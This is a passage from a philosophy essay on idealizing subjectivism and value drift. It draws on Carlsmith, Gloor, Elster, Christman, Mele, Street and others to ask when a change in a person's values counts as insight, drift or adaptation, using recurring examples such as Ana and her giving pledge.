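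In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) calls this position idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, if and only if she would favour it after some process of idealization, and that it is valuable because she would favour it. Favouring something can mean wanting it, caring about it, endorsing it or planning to bring it about. The process might give her all the relevant facts, help her imagine them vividly, or make her values consistent. What is valuable relative to her gives her reasons to act, but it need not give other people reasons.

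The words "and because" separate this view from realism. A realist could agree that a perfectly informed person would favour kindness, because she would notice that it really is valuable. A subjectivist holds that kindness is valuable relative to her because she would favour it. The view would still be subjectivism even if everyone would end up favouring the same things, as long as their attitudes explained the value.

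Philosophers developed versions of this idea well before Carlsmith. In the 1980s Peter Railton imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he fully understood his body and his situation, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, and Railton holds that this makes clear fluids good for him. Michael Smith, the moderate internalist, holds that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.

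Both treat the ideal self as an adviser rather than a model to imitate. Smith discusses a squash player who has lost so humiliatingly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player would lash out if he got that close, so his calm self would advise him to leave the court.

Carlsmith gives several examples of mistakes that the view can explain. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without feelings. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the same money would probably save several lives, and he would give it away if he imagined those lives vividly. Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realized she was mainly trying to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't.

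Only Alfred is simply wrong about how to get what he wants. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism appeals to people partly because they think of every case as being like Alfred's. Denny already has the facts. To call him mistaken, we have to assume that vivid imagination shows him what he values rather than just swaying him. He could reasonably ask why he should trust the state of mind in which he is most easily moved.

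The view also implies that someone who wanted only to cause suffering, and would still want to however much she learned, would be making no mistake. Smith hoped to avoid this by arguing that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires. Most anti-realists doubt this, so although they can oppose her and lock her up, they can't say that she has overlooked something.

### A house by a lake

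Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of a series of essays on moral anti-realism, describes in some detail what it would take to be better informed. Gloor tried to stay open to arguments that fitted his deepest intuitions, and looking back, he does not feel that his moral opinions changed at random. He wants to be able to call many of the resulting changes insight rather than failures of goal preservation.

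Gloor proposes imagining a *reflection procedure*, which consists of an environment (the options a person has while she reflects) and a strategy (how she uses them). In his favourite environment, she lives in comfort for as long as she likes. A well-meaning, superintelligent AI adviser explains the schools of philosophy as neutrally as it can. She can have simulated copies of herself live through experiments. One copy might read the same philosophers in a different order, and another might grow up poor or as a man. She can also talk to simulated historical figures, or let one of the copies decide for her. At the end, she or the copy states precisely what she values, and these stated values are her idealized values.

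Nobody can do this, but a person can try to guess how it would turn out. People do something similar when they ask what they would think if they weren't so angry, or if they had seen the place they are arguing about.

Strategies range from conservative to open-minded. Someone with a conservative strategy guards some of her opinions, which Gloor calls *convictions*, against drift. A Quaker might arrive at the lake ready to rethink everything except her opposition to war. She would still listen to arguments for war, but if one persuaded her, she would want to know exactly how before she trusted it. Someone with an open-minded strategy has few convictions and tries to learn as much as possible before forming more. She can't do this forever, because she has to end up valuing something.

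If moral realism were true, it would be obvious when to form a conviction: once one could see the right answer. An anti-realist can say something similar if open-minded reflection would lead a given person to one set of values. But reflection might not do that, and then the person would have to create her values partly by committing to them. Gloor thinks the truth lies between these two possibilities, but that people underestimate how much they have to create.

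One reason is that setting up the reflection already takes judgement. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may affect her conclusions, and if she brings friends, she may come to favour their values because she is fond of them. Nobody near the lake is poor or ill, so a woman who would devote her life to relieving hunger if she saw it every day might instead choose something like writing the novel she has always wanted to write. The order in which she hears arguments and the adviser's choice of words can also matter.

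She may also go wrong in more dramatic ways. She might enter a simulation to study pleasure and stay for centuries, or hear an argument that persuades only by exploiting a quirk of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to keep eating it. They might feel convinced of a morality centred on sweets, though anyone watching would suspect that something had gone wrong.

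The same person might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she considers the arguments. Suppose a doctor hears the best case for impartiality early on and concludes that her patients abroad matter as much as her own brothers. If she had first spent a year thinking about loyalty, she would have concluded that they don't. If nothing about her shows that one of these lines of reflection represents her better than the other, her values are *under-defined* on this point. They may be definite on other points, since she might condemn cruelty however she reflected.

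Gloor compares this to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter train for different kinds of fitness, and neither is wrong about what fitness is. Learning that sprinters exist gives a woman who loves distance running no reason to stop. He thinks an anti-realist can similarly hold a moral view wholeheartedly while accepting that other careful people would end up with a different one.

### When a change of mind is insight

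With this account, we can say more about a change than that a later self approves of it. The teacher's change is insight if she would have condemned caning in nearly every careful run of reflection that started from who she was at 30. It is a failure of goal preservation if she would nearly always have decided to keep caning. If the runs divide evenly, she has settled a question that her values left open, and there was nothing for her to discover. A defender of this account should also, like realists, exclude lucky changes from insight. If the teacher gave up caning only because the new head disapproved, she may have arrived at her idealized values without learning anything.

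A person's earlier and later selves can therefore both be wrong. A man may be a nationalist at 20 and a cynic at 50, though no careful, well-informed reflection would lead him to either view. This is an advantage over the view that no standpoint is privileged, on which he can be wrong only by the standards of one self or another.

We can't run the procedure, so our verdicts are guesses, though they can still be good ones. If the teacher had always said that inflicting pain for no purpose was wrong, and believed that caning improved behaviour, then good evidence that it didn't would probably have led her to conclude that caning was wrong. It is much harder to guess what she would have concluded about how strict a school should be.

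### The novel that makes egoists

Carlsmith writes that idealizing subjectivism had been something like his best guess about metaethics, but he came to doubt that it can provide an authoritative standard. His main difficulty is how to distinguish idealization from distortion, since brainwashing also turns a confused person into someone with definite values.

For some imaginary agents, we could easily check whether idealization had left their values unchanged. Clippy is a robot whose programmers have written, in a particular slot, that it should make as many paperclips as possible. We could give Clippy more knowledge and check that the slot still held the same instruction. But we wouldn't need to idealize Clippy, because we could find out what it values by reading the slot. People have no such slot. They have a jumble of feelings, habits and opinions, and idealization is supposed to determine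 what values these amount to. We therefore can't require the process to leave a person's values unchanged, because there is no settled set of values to preserve until it is over.

The better-informed self may also be very strange. Joe Carlsmith imagines a "galaxy Joe" with a brain the size of a galaxy, since no human brain could hold all the facts. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. The machines are not conscious, and he can't explain their appeal, except that it is a little like happiness. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith knows that he would agree if he had gone through the same process, but he doesn't know whether he would then have seen something precious or lost his way.

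A more everyday example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If becoming better informed includes reading it, her idealized values may be those of an egoist. She now regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but she knows that after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. Even if she can predict her own reaction perfectly, she can't tell from that which description is right.

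Carlsmith adds the example of a machine that gives people intense bliss. Those who use it come to think that nothing is better than being in it, because their brains respond to it much as they do to travel, good food or love, only more strongly. They may have become addicts who approve of their addiction, or they may have found out how good bliss is.

One way to recognize manipulation is to ask whether the persuader could have instilled any belief by the same method. If an orator's thrilling voice could make a crowd believe anything, the crowd's belief is little evidence of the merits of what he said. The test seems to work for a sect whose recruits, after weeks without food, would accept whatever the leader told them.

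But the test is too narrow. The egoist novel passes it, because it affects readers through what it says, and an equally well-written novel in praise of charity might not change anyone. Carlsmith worries that there could be many ideas that take hold of people because of their particular content. The test may also condemn too much. Most people love the town where they grew up, and would have loved another town if they had grown up there, but they don't usually conclude that someone has manipulated them.

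An anti-realist also can't defend the test as a realist can, by saying that an orator who could convince people of anything is a poor guide to the truth. On her view, there is no independent truth about value for him to be a poor guide to. (Tests that look further into the causes of a change may do better.) She could still say that she wants her values to depend on what people tell her and not on their tone of voice. That would be a sensible standard, but she would have chosen it, and the altruist would still not know whether to read the novel.

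### Who decides what counts as ideal?

Defenders could try to specify the right procedure without consulting the person's own attitudes. Full information is the most natural candidate, and Carlsmith finds it the most tempting. Someone who knows everything about the world has nothing left to learn about it, and what she then wants is up to her.

One problem is that some people don't want full information. A widower might prefer never to learn whether his wife was faithful, and it is unclear why his values should depend on what he would think if he were forced to find out. Another is that a fully informed self would be very different from the original one. It would be odd to decide whether to put down an old dog by asking what the dog would want if it understood the universe, and Carlsmith wonders whether the same is true of people.

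The most serious problem is that facts don't settle conflicts between values. A woman who knows everything about her career and her children still has to decide how much each matters. Defenders try to settle such conflicts by adding conditions, such as calm, empathy and freedom from bias. But a union organizer might say that she sees an injustice clearly only when she is angry. If there is no truth about value, we can't show that calm people get closer to it, and choosing calm is itself one of the value judgements that the procedure was meant to deliver. The same goes for requiring consistency, and for deciding how much weight to give simple principles over intuitions about cases. Physicists can check whether simple theories tend to be true, but that doesn't explain why a person's values should be simple.

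A subjectivist may therefore prefer to ask the person herself which procedure she trusts. If she trusts calm reflection more than anger, then calm reflection is the right procedure for her. This fits subjectivism, but she may be undecided about procedures too. Someone with a devout mother and a sceptical father may trust both prayer and debate. Telling her to use whichever procedure is best doesn't help, because she hasn't decided which one that is. Observing her choices may not help either, since they might depend on the weather or on what she had read that week.

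It is also unclear why a person's attitudes about her own attitudes should take priority. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wants to be rid of that desire. We may let the second desire overrule the first, but perhaps only because we dislike malice. Huckleberry Finn reproaches himself for being too weak to betray Jim. If idealization removed every feeling a person wanted to be rid of, it might well remove Huck's sympathy for Jim and leave him with the morality of slaveholders.

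Finally, if a person's present trust in a procedure settled the matter, she could not be mistaken to trust it. But people do doubt their procedures when they see the results. Suppose a man has always believed in following the best argument wherever it leads, and finds that doing so would make him stop caring about his sister. He may reasonably doubt the procedure instead of giving up his concern for her. Other people might choose procedures that would keep them ignorant forever, and we want to say that they would not have chosen them if they had thought harder.

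That suggests using the attitudes a person would have once she was idealized. But we would first need to know which idealization to use, which is what we were trying to find out. Requiring only that she approve of the procedure afterward doesn't help. Carlsmith calls this self-ratification "too cheap". The altruist who reads the novel will be glad she read it, since she now thinks altruism was foolish. A competent brainwasher could make someone devote herself to making paperclips and feel grateful for the change.

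Or we could demand more and more checking. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years and taking no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. But a hundred copies, a longer time, or another layer of checks might each catch something that this process missed. A realist could treat this as the familiar problem that methods are imperfect. It is worse for a subjectivist, who thinks the result of the process makes something valuable and so needs some process to be the one that counts.

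### Advisers who can't give orders

These objections matter less if most reasonable procedures would lead a person to similar conclusions. Nobody knows whether they would, but even if they diverge, they may still agree on a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and thinks that none of the remotely plausible ones would favour torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to spend his life on either. A concept can be useful without a sharp boundary, as "bald" is. The view seems to imply that the teacher was wrong to cane children for no benefit, though it may not settle how the doctor should weigh her brothers against strangers.

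Carlsmith keeps two fairly modest claims. People can be wrong about how to achieve what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give the conclusions of various imaginary selves. A friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would not have to obey that self. If he would become such a person under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to make of it.

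He finds such imaginary selves useful as advisers. One is a ghost version of himself with unlimited patience that can travel anywhere and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts it partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. When he imagines the ghost making copies of itself and founding a civilization, he trusts the ghosts less as they become harder to understand. Eventually the question of whether they are still right hardly seems to have an answer, and he would just have to decide whether to follow them.

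Carlsmith also thinks that a person who only tries to conform to her ideal self would be stuck if she became that self. To decide what to do, she would ask what she would do if she were fully informed, but she already is, so she would be back at the same question. At some point she has to choose without looking to anyone else for the answer. Carlsmith compares this to existentialism and calls such a choice infallible in a sense, because there is nothing for it to get wrong. He admits he hasn't worked out how it differs from picking at random, though he notes that people are usually not indifferent between the options.

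If he is right, many changes of values are neither insight nor drift. Suppose a woman decides at 40 to put music before politics, after thinking hard and finding nothing that settles the matter. She has not discovered that music matters more, nor has she lost her old values through habit and comfort. She will probably say she has learned what matters to her, but it would be more accurate to say she has decided it.

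Gloor quotes Carlsmith's conclusion and agrees with much of it. He expects that even with unlimited information and time, many people would still feel they might be going about their moral thinking in the wrong way. They would have to commit themselves at some point to avoid under-defined values. Leaving everything to future reflection is also a commitment, because it means trusting a procedure more than one's present intuitions. Gloor thinks no single moment for forming convictions is right for everyone. Someone who doesn't yet understand the options has a good reason to wait, while someone who understands them well and fears that reflection would make her drift away from something important has a good reason to form convictions now.

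In 2025 Gloor defended this position in a discussion under *Reminder*, an online essay which argues that morality is an unsolved problem. He described morality as "real but under-defined", meaning that several answers are defensible but others are plainly mistakes, like that of a fourteen-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading one book. He also argued that reasoning can't end until a person takes some basic assumptions for granted, so she may as well trust the intuitions she has now. Wei Dai, who has long written about how philosophical reflection can go wrong, asked why she shouldn't wait, since people will probably have much better tools later for working out where a set of assumptions leads. He also asked whether Gloor would have advised people a thousand years ago to lock in their assumptions.

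Part of Gloor's reply was that he could not have put the same energy into philosophy if he had expected to stay uncertain about most of it. That explains why he formed convictions but hardly justifies them. He gave better answers when a reader of his earlier essay raised a similar objection. He said that a conviction is much weaker than a rule one can never revise, and that some questions can't wait. Someone who puts off deciding how much to care about others until she is wiser still has to live by some answer in the meantime. But Dai's example remains strong, because a landowner in the year 1000 who guarded his convictions about serfs would have been protecting them from the arguments he most needed to hear.

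### Errors that no improvement would remove

Simon Blackburn reaches a similar account of moral error from a theory about moral language. Expressivists hold that when people call something wrong, they express an attitude more like a desire than a belief about the world. With his *quasi-realism*, Blackburn tries to show that expressivists can still speak of moral truth and error like everybody else. He explains a moral error as an attitude that a person would give up if their sensibility improved, for example if they became better informed or more coherent. On this account, a man who thinks it is fine to eat meat but adds that he might be mistaken is allowing that such an improvement might lead him to give up this attitude.

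The man judges what would be an improvement by his own standards, so he doesn't need a neutral definition of improvement. This avoids some of the trouble about choosing a procedure. The altruist can say that reading the novel would make her worse. But if she reads it, she will judge by an egoist's standards and conclude that it made her better. Blackburn's account gives her no way to decide which standards to trust.

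Andy Egan raises another objection in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007). He grants that the account explains many ordinary worries about being wrong. His objection concerns *stable* beliefs, which no improvement would lead the person to abandon. Suppose Ruth believes that killing animals for food is wrong, Miriam believes that it isn't, and both beliefs are stable. Ruth can say that Miriam is mistaken and would stay mistaken however much she improved. But if being mistaken means that some improvement would make Ruth drop her own belief, that belief can't be both stable and mistaken. She therefore has to conclude that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that she can't be.

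That looks smug, and Miriam could say the same about Ruth. In *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, Blackburn (2009) replies that quasi-realists don't have to accept the conclusion. He argues that the claim that whatever is stable in one's own outlook must be true is itself a moral position, and a conceited one, which a quasi-realist can reject like anybody else. This seems right about what Ruth should say, but it doesn't explain what she would be worried about when she said it. Other philosophers have objected that Egan's challenge returns at this point.

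Several later replies try to fill the gap. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor suggests that when Ruth says she might be mistaken, she is expressing moral uncertainty. She need not be predicting how she would change if she improved, so the stability of her belief no longer rules out the doubt. The expressivist then has to explain what moral uncertainty is if moral judgements are attitudes like desires, a question Beddor also takes up. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) asks what is wrong with smugness and argues that the worry looks less serious once we understand that vice. Ruth can listen to Miriam, take her arguments seriously and change her mind often, whatever her theory implies about beliefs that would survive every improvement.

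Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, tries to remove the asymmetry. He keeps the idea that mistaken judgements are those that improvement would undo, but argues that when reasonable people disagree fundamentally, it can be indeterminate who is correct. If Ruth and her sister Miriam are both reasonable and neither would ever change her mind, Ruth is not entitled to call her own belief correct and Miriam's mistaken. This makes Ruth less smug, but many people who think that killing animals is wrong also think it would be wrong even if a thoughtful sister could never come to see it. Gamester's Ruth would have to give up that second belief in the hardest cases, where Gloor would say that the matter is under-defined.

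Idealizing subjectivists have a related problem. If an altruist and an egoist have each reached their idealized values, each seems to be right relative to himself, so it is hard to say what they disagree about. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) discusses a similar charge against reductive realists, who identify facts about value with facts of some other kind. He argues that they can answer it in the same way expressivists do. The altruist could then say, from within his own outlook, that the egoist is wrong, without having to add that both are right. Streumer thinks the remaining difference between reductive realism and expressivism is unimportant. If so, anyone who borrows the expressivists' answer to relativism probably also faces Egan's question, and has to explain how even a person's most carefully idealized values might be wrong.

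On this view, whether Ana gained insight depends on where careful reflection would have led her from the values she had at 22. If she would nearly always have noticed the missing step in her argument about distance and come to accept partiality, then the Ana who read about it gained insight, while the Ana who drifted into the same opinion among her colleagues reached her idealized values without learning anything. If she would nearly always have kept giving the tenth, even with a child of her own, then the Ana who drifted has lost something by her own standards, and the Ana who read has made an honest mistake. But she might well have gone either way, depending on whether she first spent a month with her daughter or in a clinic four thousand miles away. In that case her values were under-defined, and when she says that family comes first, she is deciding this rather than discovering it. Motherhood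 raises the problem of the egoist novel again, because it is unclear whether having a child makes someone better informed.

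## The view that the cause of the change decides

When someone asked a group of effective altruists whether value drift is always bad, one of them answered that it depends on what changed the values, and gave four examples. A person may notice that two of her values conflict, think hard about it and decide which should come first. She may hit her head and wake up with a different personality. Years of propaganda may wear her down until she loves a dictator. Or she may half notice that an opinion has high status and adopt it because that is convenient. The respondent would trust only the first kind of change, and suspected that it is rare and that most changes that look like it come from propaganda or the pursuit of status.

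The writer gave no evidence for that suspicion, but sorting changes by their cause is attractive. If insight requires that a person changed her values because of something that bears on their merit, an observer can rule out many changes without knowing which values are right. Similarly, an auditor who doesn't know the true figure can often tell that someone made one up. A friend of Ana's who has no opinion about partiality could still say that Ana learned nothing about it from her colleagues' kitchens.

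The head injury is an easy case. The man who moved to the city and came to value long dinners is harder, because he and his old self would disagree about whether the dinners gave him evidence of their value or just tempted him. So anyone who holds this view needs a way to sort causes that doesn't assume which values are right.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares that they are sour. Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, uses the story to criticize utilitarians who judge how well things are going by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls a preference that has adjusted in this way to what is available an *adaptive preference*.

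Elster explains such preferences by the discomfort of wanting things one cannot get. Something like a drive reduces the discomfort by reducing the want, without the person noticing. Propaganda can produce a similar result in a different way. When poor and powerless people glorify their rulers, their contentment suits the rulers, but Elster doubts that the rulers usually instilled it. He thinks the subjects more likely found constant frustration unbearable.

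People can also change what they want on purpose, acting on a desire about their own desires. Elster calls this *character planning*, and Stoics and Buddhists have long recommended it. Suppose a clerk doesn't get the promotion he hoped for. He may admit that he is disappointed, see that he will probably never get the job, and take up the things that his shorter hours allow. If he instead decides that the better job wasn't worth having, his preference has adapted. If he tells himself that his superiors are afraid of his ability, he has misread the situation.

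Elster thinks the results often differ as well. Adaptation tends to lower a person's opinion of what he can't have, and to go too far, while a person who plans tries to value what he has more highly. A man in a mediocre marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. These are only tendencies, and Elster concedes that one usually has to look at how the change happened.

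*Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn 2011) cites David Zimmerman's worry that Elster's account can't separate character planning from the much sadder case of a person with almost no options who knowingly gets rid of every desire that makes her unhappy. Colburn himself proposes that adaptation undermines autonomy because it is covert, meaning that the person necessarily doesn't know the explanation of her preference. The fox would find it hard to go on despising the grapes if he knew he did so because they hang too high, but the clerk can know exactly why he took up gardening and still enjoy it.

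### Sending the labourer back

Elster's test for distinguishing learning from adaptation is whether the new preference would last if the person returned to the old situation. Suppose a farm labourer would rather stay in the country than earn more in a city factory, but he moves anyway and after a few years prefers the city. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster imagines sending him back to the farm. If he learned something about the city, he still knows it there, and he should go on preferring the city. If he only got used to the city, he will probably get used to the farm again.

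Elster warns that the test can fail in both directions. An addict's new preferences may also be irreversible, though he has learned nothing that justifies them. And someone who did learn may change back because he has since learned more.

Elster finds a possible real example in a study of American soldiers during the Second World War. Soldiers in services with better chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion than soldiers in other services. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had raised their hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers may have stopped wanting promotion where it was rare, and that better chances released soldiers from this adaptation. The finding fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

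Elster also tentatively proposes a formal condition. Suppose a person has one set of options and later a different one. Write *x* P₁ *y* if she preferred *x* to *y* when she had the first set, and *x* P₂ *y* if she prefers *x* to *y* now that she has the second. If her preferences are autonomous, there should be no *x* and *y* for which

*x* P₁ *y* and *y* P₂ *x*.

Losing an option shouldn't reverse a person's preferences. A preference may fade into indifference, since there is little point in making fine distinctions among things one can't have, and indifference may turn into a preference. In Elster's invented example, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp, he comes to like the idea of being a guard best, then being free, then being a prisoner. He has reversed his preference between being a guard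 and each of the other two options.

As it stands, the condition also applies to some people who have learned something. A woman who has always preferred the car may lose her driving licence for a year and discover that she prefers the train. Her preference has reversed because she lost an option, but the loss only led her to try the train properly for the first time. If she still takes the train after she gets her licence back, that is evidence, by Elster's first test, that she learned something.

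### If Ana's income tripled

Suppose that while the treatment was taking all the money Ana could have given, she gradually came to think that giving a tenth had never been very important. Her income then triples, from 60,000 to 180,000. She can now easily afford to give a tenth, which would be 18,000 and leave her 162,000. If her old conviction comes back within a few months, her view had probably only adapted to her lack of money. If she still thinks the pledge was a mistake, she may have learned something.

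If Ana gave more after her raise, that wouldn't be enough to show that her values had adapted to having little money. A mother who had always thought that her child's urgent needs come first, and strangers' needs next, would also give more, though her values had never changed. Unlike the adapted Ana, she would have been sorry during the lean years that she couldn't give. The Ana who argued her way to partiality might give more too, because her daughter's needs don't triple with her salary. But if she learned that a parent may put her own child first, she should still believe it after the raise.

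A raise also doesn't bring back the situation Ana was in at 22. She still has a daughter, she probably has richer friends, and 18,000 may feel like a much bigger sacrifice than 6,000 did. If her concern for strangers doesn't return, she may have learned that the pledge was excessive, or she may have grown used to comfort, which can be as hard to reverse as an addiction.

The test also misses the Ana who drifted among her colleagues. She could always have given a tenth, so her values never adapted to a lack of options, and a raise would not change them. She would pass for someone who had learned better. A fairer test would be to return her to the friends she had at 22. If she spent a year with them and began converting prices into malaria nets again, that would suggest that her new view had depended on her colleagues, but it would equally suggest that her old view had depended on her friends.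 Elster makes a similar point about the labourer. If he always prefers the place where he is living, whether city or farm, his preferences don't tell us where he would be better off.

### Would she have let it happen?

Every value has causes outside the person who holds it. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that nobody is self-made, so influence alone can't make a value someone else's. Earlier philosophers, such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, had looked at whether people approve of their desires. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, Christman's main advance was to also consider how people acquired those desires.

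In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection caused her lack of resistance. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Applied to values, these conditions handle the four causes well. Someone who weighs two conflicting values is paying attention to the change and doesn't resist it. A man who has picked up his employer's politics in the hope of being liked would probably be embarrassed if he noticed the change, and would try to stop it. The woman whose sect taught her to trust fasting is happy with her conversion, but it can still fail the second condition, because hunger and a fear of doubt both make it hard to reflect.

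With a slow change, the answer may depend on when the person is supposed to notice it. If someone had shown Ana at 25 that her concern for strangers was fading because of the people she ate lunch with, she would probably have been alarmed. At 29 she might not have minded, and at 34 she might have been grateful to her colleagues for making her more relaxed. Christman could reply that she should have noticed while the change was taking place, but it took place throughout those years.

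People may also resist a change that would improve them. Suppose a racist shares a hospital room for a month with a black man, comes to like him, and loses his contempt. If he had seen on the first day what the conversations would do to him, he would have asked for another room. The change fails Christman's first condition, at least on that day, but the racist has surely learned something. Christman was trying to explain when a value is a person's own, which is a different question from whether she was right to adopt it. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman concluded that his focus on desires had been too narrow. Under his later account, the test is whether a person would feel alienated from some part of herself if she reflected on how she came by it. The racist would pass that test once he had changed, but so would many people who have become selfish and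 are comfortable with it.

### Ann and Beth

Mele's own test is whether a process bypassed the person's ability to judge. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he imagines two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day because she has thought about her life and values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally gifted but also likes to do other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has Beth brainwashed overnight to have values just like Ann's. The next morning Beth is puzzled by her new enthusiasm, thinks it over, and endorses it entirely.

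From then on the two women are alike in what they value and in how much they approve of it, so a theory based only on their present states of mind must give the same result for both. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in valuing philosophy as she does and Beth is not. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life, including her ability to assess a value before accepting it. They also left her with a value she can't simply shed, and she never asked to be brainwashed.

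This gives a clear reason for treating the man who fell off the ladder differently from the man who lost a year-long argument about meat. Propaganda is less clear, because it works partly by bypassing judgement and partly by giving people false information, which they often could have checked. When someone adopts an opinion for its status, their judgement usually isn't bypassed, since they could have examined the opinion at any time and didn't.

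The same is true of Ana among her colleagues. Nobody tampered with her judgement in those nine years, and she could have asked herself at any time whether strangers mattered less than she used to think, but she never did. By Mele's test her new values may well be her own, and people could fairly praise or blame her for them, but she hasn't learned anything. A change of values counts as insight only if the person used her capacity to judge, as well as keeping it.

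### Opting, converting and drifting

People make some changes knowingly. *Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) describes decisions so big that they change what a person believes and values, such as King Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved. In Ullmann-Margalit's sense, a person *opts* if she makes such a decision knowing that it will change her and that she can't go back, and believing that she has a real alternative. The rejected alternative stays on her mind, and she may go on comparing her life with it.

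*Converting* can look the same to an onlooker, but the convert feels she has no choice, and later she sees her old life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant, and the Apostles when they followed Jesus. She contrasts them with people like Gustav Mahler, whose formal conversion to Christianity removed an obstacle to his career. In *drifting*, people change their lives without realizing they are making a big decision. Each step seems small, and they see how far they have gone only afterwards. This idea is narrower than value drift, since it concerns what people notice and leaves open whether their reasons were good.

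Ullmann-Margalit says that we expect reasons to guide opting, whereas causes and motives typically bring about conversion. This difference doesn't separate insight from loss of values, because even someone who opts as carefully as possible has reasons only for taking the step. Her values change later, as a result of living with it. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had become. He finally had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He may have deliberated carefully about having the child, but no argument persuaded him that being boring is fine.

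A conversion can also be a response to reasons, even when it feels involuntary. A juror who has always supported harsh sentences may visit a prison, feel sick, and be unable to support them again. He would say he had no choice, and he may never have weighed the two sides. But if he changed because he saw men going mad in solitary confinement, he was responding to something that bears on the merit of his old view. So we can't classify a change by how deliberate it felt.

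### Causes that ignore the truth

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A woman who has no other source for this belief and discovers that she took the pill should stop being confident until she has looked it up. Her belief is true, but the pill would have given her the same belief if Napoleon had won, so her having it is no evidence about the battle.

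Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*, and it applies to values as follows. Something explains why a person holds a moral belief. It would have led her to hold the belief whether or not the belief was true. So unless she has independent grounds, she should be less confident. Ana's colleagues would have made her doubt that strangers have a large claim on her even if they do have one. The argument doesn't show that she is wrong, but it takes away any support that her change of mind seemed to give to her new view. (Carlsmith's question of whether a persuader could have instilled any belief by the same method is a close relative.)

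Sharon Street extends the argument to all our values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people care about. Ancestors who looked after their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants, whatever the moral truth was. Moral realists then have two options. They can say that natural selection had no connection with the moral truth, but then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values came anywhere near that truth. Or they can say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation, since it is simpler to suppose that caring for children helped people reproduce by keeping the children alive.

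Street's examples of beliefs that evolution explains include the belief that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers. At 22, Ana might have welcomed this explanation as a reason to distrust partiality. But her own argument began with the sick child next door, and evolution can also explain why people who depended on their neighbours came to care about them. Peter Singer has argued that such explanations discredit many of our intuitions but not an impartial concern for everyone's interests, which he thinks owes more to reason. Guy Kahane (2011) objects that an impartial person still has to believe that suffering is bad, and hardly any belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If Street's argument works against realism, it lowers a realist's confidence in the old values as much as in the new ones, so it gives Ana no reason to exchange one set for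 the other.

Street doesn't recommend giving up our values, either. She concludes that no truth about value exists independently of what people value, so evolution can't have led us away from it. Those who accept this can still debunk particular changes, but they have to judge those changes by what a person would value on reflection.

Debunking therefore seems more useful against a single change of mind than against all of a person's values. When a man discovers that he changed his mind about taxes in the month he inherited a house, he can set that change aside and consult the rest of his values, but he would have none left to consult if an evolutionary explanation discredited them all. Debunking a single conviction also works on early commitments, though. If Ana pledged because everyone she admired was signing up, their example would have moved her even if strangers had no such claim, so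 she should trust her old conviction no more than the one her colleagues gave her.

One effective altruist has argued that random influences should worry at least those people with unusual values, because such influences will mostly push them back towards the average. If altruism is rare, random influences probably do push altruists that way. But they would also push a person with unusually bad values towards the average, which would improve his values. So the argument gives altruists a reason to worry only if they already have grounds for thinking their values are better than average.

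### Accidents of birth and missed trains

Another writer argued that altruists value altruism because conditions in their lives caused them to, and that they need not mind if those conditions change. A critic replied that every value anyone holds has such causes, so the argument would leave no value worth keeping. The critic thought that having decent values was good luck, and that people have no more reason to worry about the values they might have had than the winner of a race has to worry that someone else might have won.

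The critic is right that an accidental cause can't by itself discredit a value. A woman who met her husband because she missed a train has no reason to love him less. But she doesn't think everyone ought to love him, whereas Ana at 22 believed that strangers have a claim on anyone who can easily help them. If a belief about what everyone ought to do depends on which friends a person happened to make at university, it is reasonable to be a little less sure of it.

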